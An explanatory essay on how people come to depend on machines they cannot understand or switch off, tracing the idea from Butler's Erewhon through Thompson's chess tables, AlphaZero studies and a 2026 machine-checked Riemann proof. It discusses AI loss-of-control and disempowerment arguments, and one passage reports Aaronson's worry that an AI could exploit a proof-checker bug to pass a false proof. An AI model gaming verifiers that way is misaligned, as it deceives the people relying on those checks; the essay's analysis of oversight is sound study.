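# Dependence on machines that people cannot understand or switch off

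## The argument and the ideas it uses

Some writers on technology have argued that people could lose the ability to direct or switch off their machines without any machine ever turning against them. Machines get better than people at certain kinds of work and do it in ways that people cannot follow. People use them anyway, since the results are good, and let go of the means of doing the work themselves. By the time somebody wants to stop a machine, stopping it would do more damage than leaving it on, or nobody can tell which would be worse. The idea is older than the computer. In steps, it runs like this:

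1. Machines come to do some tasks better than the people who designed them.
2. People can no longer follow how the machines reach their results.
3. People rely on the results all the same, because the results are good.
4. The skills and institutions that could take the machines' place shrink.
5. Stopping the machines becomes too late, too costly or too hard to judge.

A hypothetical hospital buys a system for finding lung cancer on chest scans. In its first year, the system flags tumours that the hospital's radiologists miss. The manufacturer cannot explain what the system detects in terms the radiologists can use, but they act on the flags anyway and save patients who would have died. Ten years later, most of the radiologists have retired, the hospital has not replaced them, and the local medical school has stopped teaching students to read scans by eye. A doctor now suspects that the system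 has begun to miss one type of tumour. The first patients it missed are already past treatment. If the hospital switched the system off, only two people could read its four hundred scans a day. Those two cannot tell whether the doctor is right, because for years the hospital's best evidence of who has cancer has been the system's own output.

The first four steps are empirical claims. An inspector at the hospital could compare the tumours the system finds with those the radiologists find, test whether anyone can explain or predict its mistakes, count how often doctors overrule it, and time the remaining staff as they read scans unaided. The answers will differ between systems and can change over time, because people may find a good explanation next year for a system that nobody can explain now. The fifth step is mostly an inference. A hospital can estimate the effects of a shutdown, or even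 rehearse one, but nobody can observe in advance that it will come too late.

The links between the steps are also inferences, and they are easier to miss. A machine can be better than people at a task and still be understandable to them. A pocket calculator beats almost everyone at long division, yet anyone who wants to can follow the method. Reliance need not weaken skills if the hospital has its radiologists read a share of the scans unaided every week. And one hospital's trouble may not extend to a whole society, because patients can be sent to other hospitals, unless those hospitals all bought the same system.

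Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly insist on a separate argument for each step of a much larger claim, that AI could permanently disempower people. In their account, people hand over important decisions, their agency erodes, and they lose any realistic way to get it back. Delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can undo the arrangement.

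None of the five steps requires a machine with hostile aims, or any aims. The hospital's system, for example, assigns numbers to pictures. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that even the worst outcomes require neither consciousness nor malice, since badly specified objectives, harmful human use and unsafe institutional incentives can cause them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. This makes the argument easier to accept in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a machine that wants things. But if nothing is resisting, people could change course at any point before the last step, so the argument needs to include a reason why they don't.

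### Understanding, verification and control

Understanding means being able to say why an output is right and to predict when the system that produced it will fail. Verification means establishing that an output is correct, which people can do without understanding. If the system flags a lump on a scan, a surgeon can take a tissue sample and a pathologist can examine it under a microscope to find out whether the flag was right. Nobody has to know what in the scan caused the flag. Much of medicine works this way. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

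Surgeons do not take samples from patients whose scans came back clear, so the hospital catches false alarms quickly but rarely finds a missed tumour until the patient falls ill. Someone who understood how the system worked might predict which tumours it would miss.

A system is opaque when people cannot follow its steps from input to output. Opacity is different from secrecy, because a manufacturer could give a hospital the entire program and the hospital could still be unable to understand how it works.

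Control takes more than an off switch. Chin and colleagues describe a control loop that repeats three functions in order: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do about it, and intervening. Each new round of sensing picks up the effects of the last intervention. A thermostat does all three for a room's temperature. For the hospital, sensing means noticing that the system has started to miss tumours, deciding means choosing whether to suspend it, and intervening means suspending it and putting something in its place.

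Any of these can fail while the others work. Chin and colleagues count lagging indicators among the failures of sensing, and deaths from lung cancer can come years after a missed scan. Decisions can stall, and interventions can come at the wrong time. The off switch belongs only to the last part of the loop, so a hospital with a working switch has still lost control if nobody can tell when to press it. Chin and colleagues also adopt a condition that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Anyone who wants to stay in control needs enough capacity to counteract whatever the environment produces, and two radiologists facing four hundred scans a day lack that capacity.

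They lack a fallback, meaning the people, skills and equipment that can take over when a system stops. Dependence is reliance to the point where stopping a system would cause serious loss because no adequate substitute is ready. If the hospital runs every scan through the system but keeps enough practised radiologists to carry on alone, it relies on the system heavily but does not depend on it. If it lets those radiologists go, it becomes dependent, even though the machine is the same and the hospital's board has the same right to cancel the contract as on the day it signed.

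### Why designers do not know how a trained network works

Suppose a programmer wrote the hospital's system by hand. It might contain a rule such as "if a spot is wider than eight millimetres and has a ragged edge, flag the scan". When the program got a case wrong, someone could find the line responsible, see why it gave that result, and change it. The reasoning is there to read because a person wrote it down. (Hand-written programs can outgrow their readers too, as Donald Michie and Rory Johnston argued in 1984.)

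Most modern AI comes about differently. Engineers build a neural network, a large arrangement of simple calculating units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ puts out

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is one more adjustable number and f is a fixed function, often one that simply turns negative totals into zero. The brightness of every point on the scan goes in at one end. A single number, the estimated chance of cancer, comes out at the other.

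At the start the weights are random and the estimates are worthless. Training improves them. Engineers feed in a scan whose diagnosis they already know, and an algorithm measures how far off the estimate was. Call that error L. The algorithm then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

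Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. The process repeats with more scans until the estimates are good.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a network that processes images, the first layers tend to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces. The edge detectors form without engineers designing them, because weights that respond to edges happen to reduce the error. The same training method, with billions or trillions of examples, produces the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

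The engineers know the layout of the network, the training examples, the rule for adjusting the weights and the final value of every weight, but they don't know what method those weights add up to. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". If a doctor asks why the network flagged a particular scan, the complete answer is an enormous list of multiplications. There may be no single place in that list that corresponds to a feature such as a ragged edge, since networks spread what they represent across many components. The network might even be responding to something no doctor would accept as a reason, such as a mark left by the scanner on the ward with the sickest patients. Its accuracy on that hospital's past cases would not reveal this.

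Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work backwards from a model's weights to the method it uses. Barez and colleagues show how hard it is to reach a complete explanation with the example of group operations, which are rules for combining things, like adding hours on a clock face. People already understood the mathematics of these operations thoroughly. In 2023 a team proposed an explanation of how neural networks carry them out. The next year another team argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered an alternative. In 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a broader one that incorporated them. For models in general, Barez and colleagues judge that current methods explain only a fraction of what the models do.

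Barez and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether people need this kind of understanding. If engineers could guarantee a system's safety by some other means, they might not need to know how it worked. For the near term, Barez and colleagues think engineers will need to know, because looking inside a model can expose failures that tests of its behaviour miss. The argument from dependence depends heavily on the answer, because opacity matters less as verification improves. A hospital that could check every clear scan with little effort would have little reason to worry about what happens between the model's layers.

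### Butler and the machines of *Erewhon*

The earliest statement of the argument is Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, published on 13 June 1863 in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, which he signed "Cellarius", applied the theory of evolution to watches and steam engines and concluded that people were creating their own successors. Butler wrote that people would in time be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. The letter describes a growing number of people spending their lives tending machinery, without describing a revolt.

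Butler wanted every machine destroyed at once, with no exceptions. If anyone called that impossible, he said, this would prove that "the mischief is already done" and the servitude has begun. The reply is clever, but whether people can give something up is a poor test of whether they control it. People cannot give up farming either, yet they still control it, because they can choose what to plant and change their minds the following year.

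He returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about an imaginary country that long ago destroyed most of its machines. The narrator translates the "Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the country to destroy them. Its author imagines that every machine vanishes in a moment, down to the last knife and scrap of clothing, along with all knowledge of how to make more. Then, he writes, "we should become extinct in six weeks". A few survivors might linger, but within a year or two they would be worse than monkeys.

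Butler's claim that people would survive only six weeks depends heavily on his assumption that they lose their knowledge as well as their machines. If only the machines vanished, the survivors could start making knives again the same afternoon. His scenario is a fair picture of the danger only if people really do lose their skills when they stop practising them.

The treatise draws a more moderate conclusion than the letter. People cannot do without machinery altogether, so they should quickly destroy as many machines as they can spare, because a rebellion will do more harm the longer they delay it. The treatise also explains why people don't change course while they still can. Anyone who neglects to adopt better machines falls behind competitors who do, so each person does well by helping the machines along, or, as Butler adds, "at least he thinks so". This argument is the strongest part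 of the treatise, and it doesn't depend on a theory of mechanical evolution. It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant the rest, since he later hinted that the chapters were partly a parody of careless reasoning by analogy.

A competent mechanic could take apart a steam engine of Samuel Butler's time and say what every piece was for. Computers could not be understood this way, and they also revived the larger fear of machines overtaking people. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long. He thought people would struggle to understand what the machines were saying, and that the machines would at some stage take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that a machine far better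 than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Both were thinking of machines that surpass people in every respect. The argument from dependence also applies to much less capable machines. Norbert Wiener (1960) recognized this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, where he warned that people might understand what a fast machine had done only long after it had finished. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy introduced the idea of a slow drift into dependence to a wide readership by quoting a passage from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

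## Why a correct answer can be impossible to understand

In 1977 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, took a chess program to a conference in Toronto. It played only endings in which one side has a king and a queen and the other has a king and a rook. The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters considered that win routine. Thompson invited Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, and Lawrence Day, the champion of Canada, to play the side with the queen against his program. They tried many times and could not win, although every position they faced was winning. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, used the episode to argue that a machine can give correct answers that even experts cannot understand.

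### Thompson's table

The program did almost no calculation during a game, because Thompson had already used a computer to find the best move in every possible position of the four pieces and had stored the results in a table. Friedel (2018) describes the method in *How God plays chess*, as Thompson explained it to him.

It starts from the end of the game. The computer lists every legal position and marks with a zero those in which the side with the rook is in checkmate. It then takes back one move from each of these in every legal way. That gives the positions from which the queen's side can mate in one move, and they get a one. A position gets a two if it is the rook's turn and every legal move leads to a position marked one. The computer carries on like this until it can mark nothing more. The mark d(p) on a position p follows the rule

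d(p) = 1 + the smallest d(q), if the queen's side is to move

d(p) = 1 + the largest d(q), if the rook's side is to move

where q stands for any marked position that one legal move can reach. When it is the rook's turn, the computer waits until every reachable position has a mark, because an unmarked one might be an escape.

The calculation took half a day on a Bell Labs mainframe. The highest mark was 61 half-moves, so the queen's side never needs more than 31 moves of its own. (Michie and Johnston counted four million positions and Friedel 1.9 million, perhaps because only one of the totals counts each arrangement twice, once for each side's turn.) To defend with the rook, the program looks up every position it can reach and moves to the one with the highest mark.

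The main rule masters learn for this ending is to keep the king and rook together so that the king can protect the rook. Thompson's program repeatedly separated them, because this could sometimes delay defeat by a few moves. Berliner and Day were baffled, and when they asked what the strategy was, Thompson could only tell them that the move was in the table.

Berliner and Day had no explanation for the moves that was shorter than the table itself, even though nobody was hiding anything from them. The method is simple, and the program that produced the answers was easy to verify. The answers were easy to verify too, because anyone can check an entry in the table against the entries one move away.

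Other strong players also failed at first. In 1978 Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, played the side with the queen in one of the two positions that need all 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and after 45 moves Browne saw that he would not meet that limit. He studied the ending, and later that month he played a second game from a different position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. Friedel tells a similar story about Peter Leko, who stayed at his house at the age of 14. Leko lost his way against the computer one day, worked out a winning strategy in bed, and played it without a mistake the next day.

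Chess writers have since divided the win into stages, each with an aim that a player can remember. Some of their recommended lines take a few moves longer than the table's, because a slower, more systematic win is easier for a person to find.

People did come to understand the ending, though nobody has learned the table. Berliner and Day failed because they didn't yet have the right concepts, and Browne and Leko show that a person could find enough of them in a night or a few weeks. Toronto is therefore a weaker example of permanent incomprehension than it first appears. Still, some tables may have no summary that a person could learn. Computers have since solved all endings with up to seven pieces, and Friedel calls the resulting play "completely incomprehensible".

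### The human window

A program can use more memory to do less calculation, or the reverse. Thompson's table is at one extreme, using an enormous amount of memory and calculating almost nothing. Look-ahead programs are at the other, storing little and calculating what would follow from each possible move. Thompson had also built a look-ahead machine, Belle, which examined several million future positions before each move and, according to Michie and Johnston, could beat 499 out of every 500 chess players.

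Suppose a player asks either machine why it made a move. The table yields only the move itself. Michie and Johnston compare it to the complaint about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates objects that a text returns the same answer however often a reader questions it. Belle could supply far more, since it could print every line it had considered, but nobody could read the printout. Between these extremes Michie and Johnston place a narrow band in which both the memory and the calculation are on a human scale. They call it the human window. (Michie's *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) already had the phrase in its subtitle.)

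A person makes about 18 mental discriminations a second during intellectual work, holds about seven items in short-term memory, and can explicitly store some ten billion bits by the age of fifty. These are rough estimates that could be off by half. At 18 discriminations a second, someone who needed one discrimination per position would take more than fifteen hours to go through a million positions without a break, and could keep only about seven of them in mind at any moment.

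To fall inside the window, a program has to hold its information in concepts that its users share. This has nothing to do with how powerful the program is, so a weak program can be harder to understand than a strong one. A designer can't bring a program into the window by adding a friendlier screen. Michie and Johnston compare this to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curve of the earth.

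The figures for memory and speed can't be the whole explanation, because the ending was just as large after Leko's night of thought as before it. Michie and Johnston observe that people who perform astonishing feats of mental arithmetic do it by finding a plan that makes the arithmetic trivial, not by calculating especially fast. So whether a problem fits the human window depends partly on whether anyone has found a short way to describe it, which no measurement of the brain can determine in advance.

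The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. The opacity is essential if the person could never know all this, because of the kind of creature he or she is. Thompson's table is essentially opaque in roughly this sense, because no human being can take in millions of entries one by one. But the ending it solves is not essentially opaque. People can find their own way to an answer even if they will never be able to follow how a machine reached it.

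### Too much information

Michie and Johnston argue that the control room at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, had the same fault as Belle's printout, which was too much information. In the first few minutes of the 1979 accident there, between 100 and 200 alarms went off. A government inspector later told Congress that he had missed a sign that hydrogen had exploded because so much else was happening in the control room. The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed inappropriate action by the operators, which it attributed to confusion.

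The comparison is imperfect. Engineers had designed all of those alarms and could have explained each one, given an afternoon. The operators had too little time and no way of telling which alarms mattered. A better-arranged panel might have solved much of the problem without changing how the reactor worked, but rearranging Thompson's table would not have helped Berliner understand what the rook was doing.

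In 1975 the company Estel Hoogovens opened a highly automated steel mill near Amsterdam, and output fell below that of plants using older methods. The operators did not fully understand the theory behind the controlling computer's programs. They stepped in late, only when something was plainly going wrong, and sometimes left the control posts altogether. The consultants who investigated wanted displays that would help operators understand the computer's decisions, not just show the state of the steel.

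From cases like these Michie and Johnston drew a theory of history. For thousands of years, they argue, technology has increased people's ability to comprehend and control their surroundings. It has also made those surroundings more complicated. What counts is the ratio

comprehension ÷ complexity

and people gain control only while comprehension grows faster. Michie and Johnston thought industrial societies had passed the turning point within the previous decade. As evidence they pointed to the growing number of people whose work was to keep track of what was going on, and they blamed complexity for much of the economic stagnation of the time.

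The ratio doesn't work as a measurement because neither quantity has a unit, and economists had plenty of other explanations for the stagnation, such as the price of oil. The theory did lead to one prediction that can be checked. Michie and Johnston wrote that there was little doubt the computers of the 1990s would be unusable if designers carried on as before. But millions of people bought those computers and used them every day with no idea how they worked. Michie and Johnston had expected people to turn away from machines they couldn't understand. The argument from dependence assumes that people will keep using them, and the 1990s support that assumption.

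In a passage about the distant future, Michie and Johnston imagine that the computers running a city's traffic, water, hospitals and banks begin to exchange data for ordinary practical reasons, and later bargain with the computers of other cities. Eventually nobody understands even the documentation. Michie and Johnston suggest that people might live in automated cities like fleas on the backs of dogs by the year 2500 or 3000.

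### Clever machines and decisions open to refutation

Michie and Johnston expected people to face the danger of what they called the ultra-clever machine before that of I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine. Economic pressure has tuned an ultra-clever machine to do its job as efficiently as possible, whether or not anyone can follow it. It need not be intelligent in any general sense. Thompson's table, for example, gives perfect moves for only one chess ending.

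Such a table is harmless while it holds only facts or chess moves, but it can cause harm when it pairs situations with actions in the world. Michie and Johnston imagine an air traffic control system that suddenly reroutes flights from the East Coast to Dallas. Its two human supervisors have to decide whether it has malfunctioned or made a brilliant decision, equivalent to separating the king and the rook. If they don't know the reason for the rerouting, they may be unable to tell.

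This difficulty grows as machines improve. Anyone who had overruled Thompson's program each time it broke the masters' rule would have made its play worse. After seeing many strange decisions turn out to be correct, supervisors learn to ignore their own alarm, even though it may one day be justified.

Michie and Johnston conclude that a responsible designer must make a system's decisions "not only scrutable but refutable". If an air defence computer reports twenty incoming missiles, the officer in charge must be able to ask what the report is based on. They had recent reason to worry, because American forces had received three false alerts of a Soviet attack over eight months in 1979 and 1980, each over within minutes. The first came from an exercise tape loaded by mistake, the second from the failure of a single chip, and the third apparently from an attempt to reproduce the second.

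People can sometimes refute a machine's decision without knowing how the machine reached it. An empty radar screen would count against a missile warning, and a tissue sample can show that the hospital's cancer system has raised a false alarm. An explanation matters most when people have no independent evidence, or no time to collect it. Michie and Johnston treat being scrutable and being refutable as a single requirement, but a society that could not make its machines scrutable might still be able to keep many of their decisions refutable.

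### Whether to give up performance for transparency

Michie and Johnston call the opposing view technomorphic. Its supporters think a machine should work in whatever way is most efficient for the machine. They argue that machines and brains have different strengths, so the best method for one will seldom be the best for the other. A world chess champion can't hold a million positions in his head, but they see no reason for a programmer to copy that limitation.

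They argue that designers should sacrifice some performance to make a system transparent, and that society can afford this because computers keep getting cheaper while people do not.

That answer covers only one of two possible drawbacks of transparency. Cheaper computers will cover the expense if a transparent program needs ten times as much computing, but they may not make up for worse answers. Michie and Johnston themselves mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could save lives but couldn't explain its conclusions. Doctors used it only under pressure from above. If an explainable replacement missed more cases, a hospital couldn't make up for them with the money it saved on hardware.

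Even then, transparency could be worth having, because doctors who see a program's reasons may catch some of its mistakes. If a program is wrong in a share e of cases and doctors correct a share c of its errors, the share of errors that reach patients is

e × (1 − c)

Imagine an opaque program that is wrong in 8 per cent of cases, none of which the doctors notice. All 8 per cent get through. A transparent program that is wrong in 12 per cent of cases does better if the doctors catch half of its errors, since only 6 per cent get through. If they catch a quarter, 9 per cent get through and the opaque program wins. (The sum leaves out the correct diagnoses that doctors would wrongly overrule, which count against the transparent program.)

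The result depends entirely on c, which a hospital could measure. But c is likely to fall as machines pull further ahead of people, because a readable reason helps only someone who can tell when it is bad. The case for giving up performance is therefore strongest where experts are still about as good as the machine. It is weakest where the machine is far better, though Michie and Johnston wanted the case to hold for the most complex systems.

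For tasks of low or moderate complexity, they accepted systems whose workings stayed hidden. A manager whose computer draws up good work schedules has little reason to ask how. They wanted openness where a problem was hard enough to need a partnership between people and machines, or where lives or the management of the economy were at stake. For these uses they foresaw certificates like those for roadworthy cars, which an authority would withhold from any system whose strategies were too complex to follow. A rule of this kind would be necessary because a firm that alone chose a more transparent but less effective system would risk losing business to competitors, much like the danger described in Samuel Butler's treatise.

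### Rule-based systems and what replaced them

Michie and Johnston recommended rule-based expert systems. To build one, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules of the form "if these things are true, conclude this". When a doctor asked how Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s, had reached a conclusion, it could list the rules it had used. Michie and Johnston wanted to extend the idea to factories, where they suggested that robots should speak aloud to each other so that a human supervisor could listen in. They took encouragement from Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build computers that would reason with large stores of knowledge and converse with their users.

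A decade later, in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, Muggleton and Michie credited the Japanese project with several technical successes, including a program that proved an open result in number theory. But its engineers never built the large stores of knowledge, and Japanese industry did not adopt the machines. An American project called CYC, which set out to give a computer a broad base of everyday knowledge, spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars without finding large-scale industrial use. In both cases, Muggleton and Michie blamed the decision to have people enter all the knowledge by hand, because there was too much of it.

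Systems that learned their rules from examples did better. Muggleton and Michie describe one at Siemens, with 30,000 rules, that took only nine person-years to develop and was in full-time use when they wrote. But the remedy still has a weakness. An engineer can read any one of the rules, but probably no one could keep track of how they all interact, so a system made of readable parts can still lie well outside the human window.

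Muggleton and Michie then proposed a compromise. They wanted software to have two layers, one that does the computing as fast as possible, and another that describes in logical form what the program is for and what it assumes, so that a user can question the program while it runs. They also defined intelligibility more precisely than Michie had. An interaction with a machine is intelligible to a user if the concepts the machine uses in it stay logically equivalent to some of the user's own concepts as both sets grow. On this definition, the computing layer can be completely alien to the user. That concedes a good deal to the technomorphs, and it creates a new problem, since somebody has to make sure that the readable layer accurately describes the other.

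Michie was right that the expert systems of the 1980s needed machine learning, but the kind that prevailed produced weights instead of rules, as neural networks took over speech recognition, translation and image recognition. In chess the technomorphs won outright. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that early programs relied on human chess knowledge, whereas AlphaZero became stronger than any human without using it. Google's DeepMind laboratory trained AlphaZero, a neural network, by having it play against itself.

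In 2019 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they adopt answers that work without an explanation. *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) traces the metaphor to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing hurried code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development, provided the programmers later rewrite the code as they understand the problem better. Aspirin was an intellectual debt until chemists explained how it works, and Thompson's table was one too.

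The metaphor of intellectual debt is useful because it allows that some borrowing is worthwhile, but it misleads by suggesting that someone keeps accounts. A bank knows what a customer owes and asks for it back, but nobody can add up the unexplained answers that a society relies on, and nothing forces the society to deal with them until one turns out to be wrong. O'Sullivan argues that the borrowing has also become less deliberate. A hospital or a credit bureau once had to buy a particular system and decide what to ask it. With generative AI, almost anyone who writes for a living can now take on intellectual debt during an ordinary day, and a well-written report no longer shows that its author understands the subject.

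### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Whether people can later come to understand a machine's correct answer depends on whether its network contains anything they could learn. Chess offers some reason for hope. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, got a more mixed result from a different, grandmaster-level network. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy dropped to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers.

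Schut and colleagues went looking for concepts that people did not already have. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of numbers that the network computes for a position, and they searched for such directions by comparing plans. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one that it had explored. They then looked for the simplest direction v along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

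minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal numbers at step t of the better line and the worse line, respectively. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours directions that involve few of those numbers. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

Most of the directions the researchers found were useless for teaching. To select the useful ones, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. They discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns in human games could account for them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

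Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each first tried to solve chess puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
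|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from a quarter to nearly half. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero's line takes two moves to get the bishop there, stopping first on a square where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn. The detour looks pointless until several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually value the queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together, so the exchange looks like a blunder. It works only because the pawn's advance exposed Black's king. A club player can follow that explanation, even if hardly anyone would have found the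 move.

The experiment is small, and Schut and colleagues offer it only as a proof of concept. They describe no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other difficult puzzles, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier for some of them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Because the researchers had filtered the concepts heavily, the scores don't show how much of what the network uses could be taught.

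It is also unclear how well the grandmasters understood what they had learned, because the puzzles did not test whether they could explain why a move was right or predict when AlphaZero would go wrong. Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters may have picked up a feel for certain positions without being able to explain it. The researchers suggest a further study in which players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. A grandmaster could then find out why a natural move fails, which Berliner and Day could not learn from the table in Toronto.

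## How far people can follow what AI produces today

Berliner and Day could at least watch Thompson's chess program one move at a time. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code, and nobody has read all of it. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years.

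The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it in terms of chance. Suppose each number x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these probabilities for all the numbers up to a million predicts about 78,630 primes, and there are actually 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large the error can ever get:

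|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C × √x × ln x

Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x, li(x) is the predicted number and C is a constant. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. They expected the function to equal zero only on a single line, called the critical line, apart from some trivial exceptions.

People who could never prove this can still understand what it claims, which matters a great deal when they come to check the proof.

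### What a proof checker certifies

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a language Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against basic rules of logic, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

The first n odd numbers always add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. To prove it, suppose that the claim holds for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and adding it gives

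n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)²

so the claim also holds for n + 1. It holds for 1, and therefore for 2, for 3 and for every number after that. In Lean, a mathematician would write out each of these steps with the rule that justifies it. The kernel compares the steps with the rules one at a time. If they all match, the theorem is proved.

Dots can also show why the result holds. Adding three dots around the corner of a single dot makes a square of four, and adding five more makes a square of nine. Each odd number is the number of dots needed to extend the square by one row and one column. Someone who has seen this knows why the total is a square, and could work out which numbers build a cube in the same way (1, 7, 19 and so on). The kernel's output for the first proof contains no such explanation, only a report of whether the steps follow.

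In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check without understanding, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. With AI, it is possible to have a logical proof that is not intelligible.

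The kernel is software and can have bugs. Aaronson points out that past bugs allowed people to prove that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a flaw to prove a false statement. Mathematicians guard against this by running several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified Alpöge's proof on 21 November. Two of the kernels they used have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked from an inert copy, because nobody had read the 17 million lines and the original files might have contained malicious code.

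Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind those theorems and found no errors.

But if the code had proved a slightly different statement from Riemann's, every kernel would still have passed it. People have to rule this out by reading the statement, which is only a few lines long. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, the checkers first had to make sure that Alpöge had proved exactly the right theorem. So people still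 have to understand part of a formal proof, but that part is a handful of lines instead of millions.

Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a given kind of error without the automated checker they normally use. For a wrong step in the original 17 million lines, it is close to zero. This seems tolerable so far. Aaronson notes that by the time Alpöge announced his proof, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that came without a Lean certificate, but none that came with one.

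### From a proof to an explanation

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of formal proof, summed up the position a few days after the announcement: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him in an account of the first ten days. Alpöge himself said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Some of his colleagues were angry about this. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous, and Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thought Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Alpöge had apparently tried, and reached more than 250,000 pages. (Superinteressante treats that number as a joke.)

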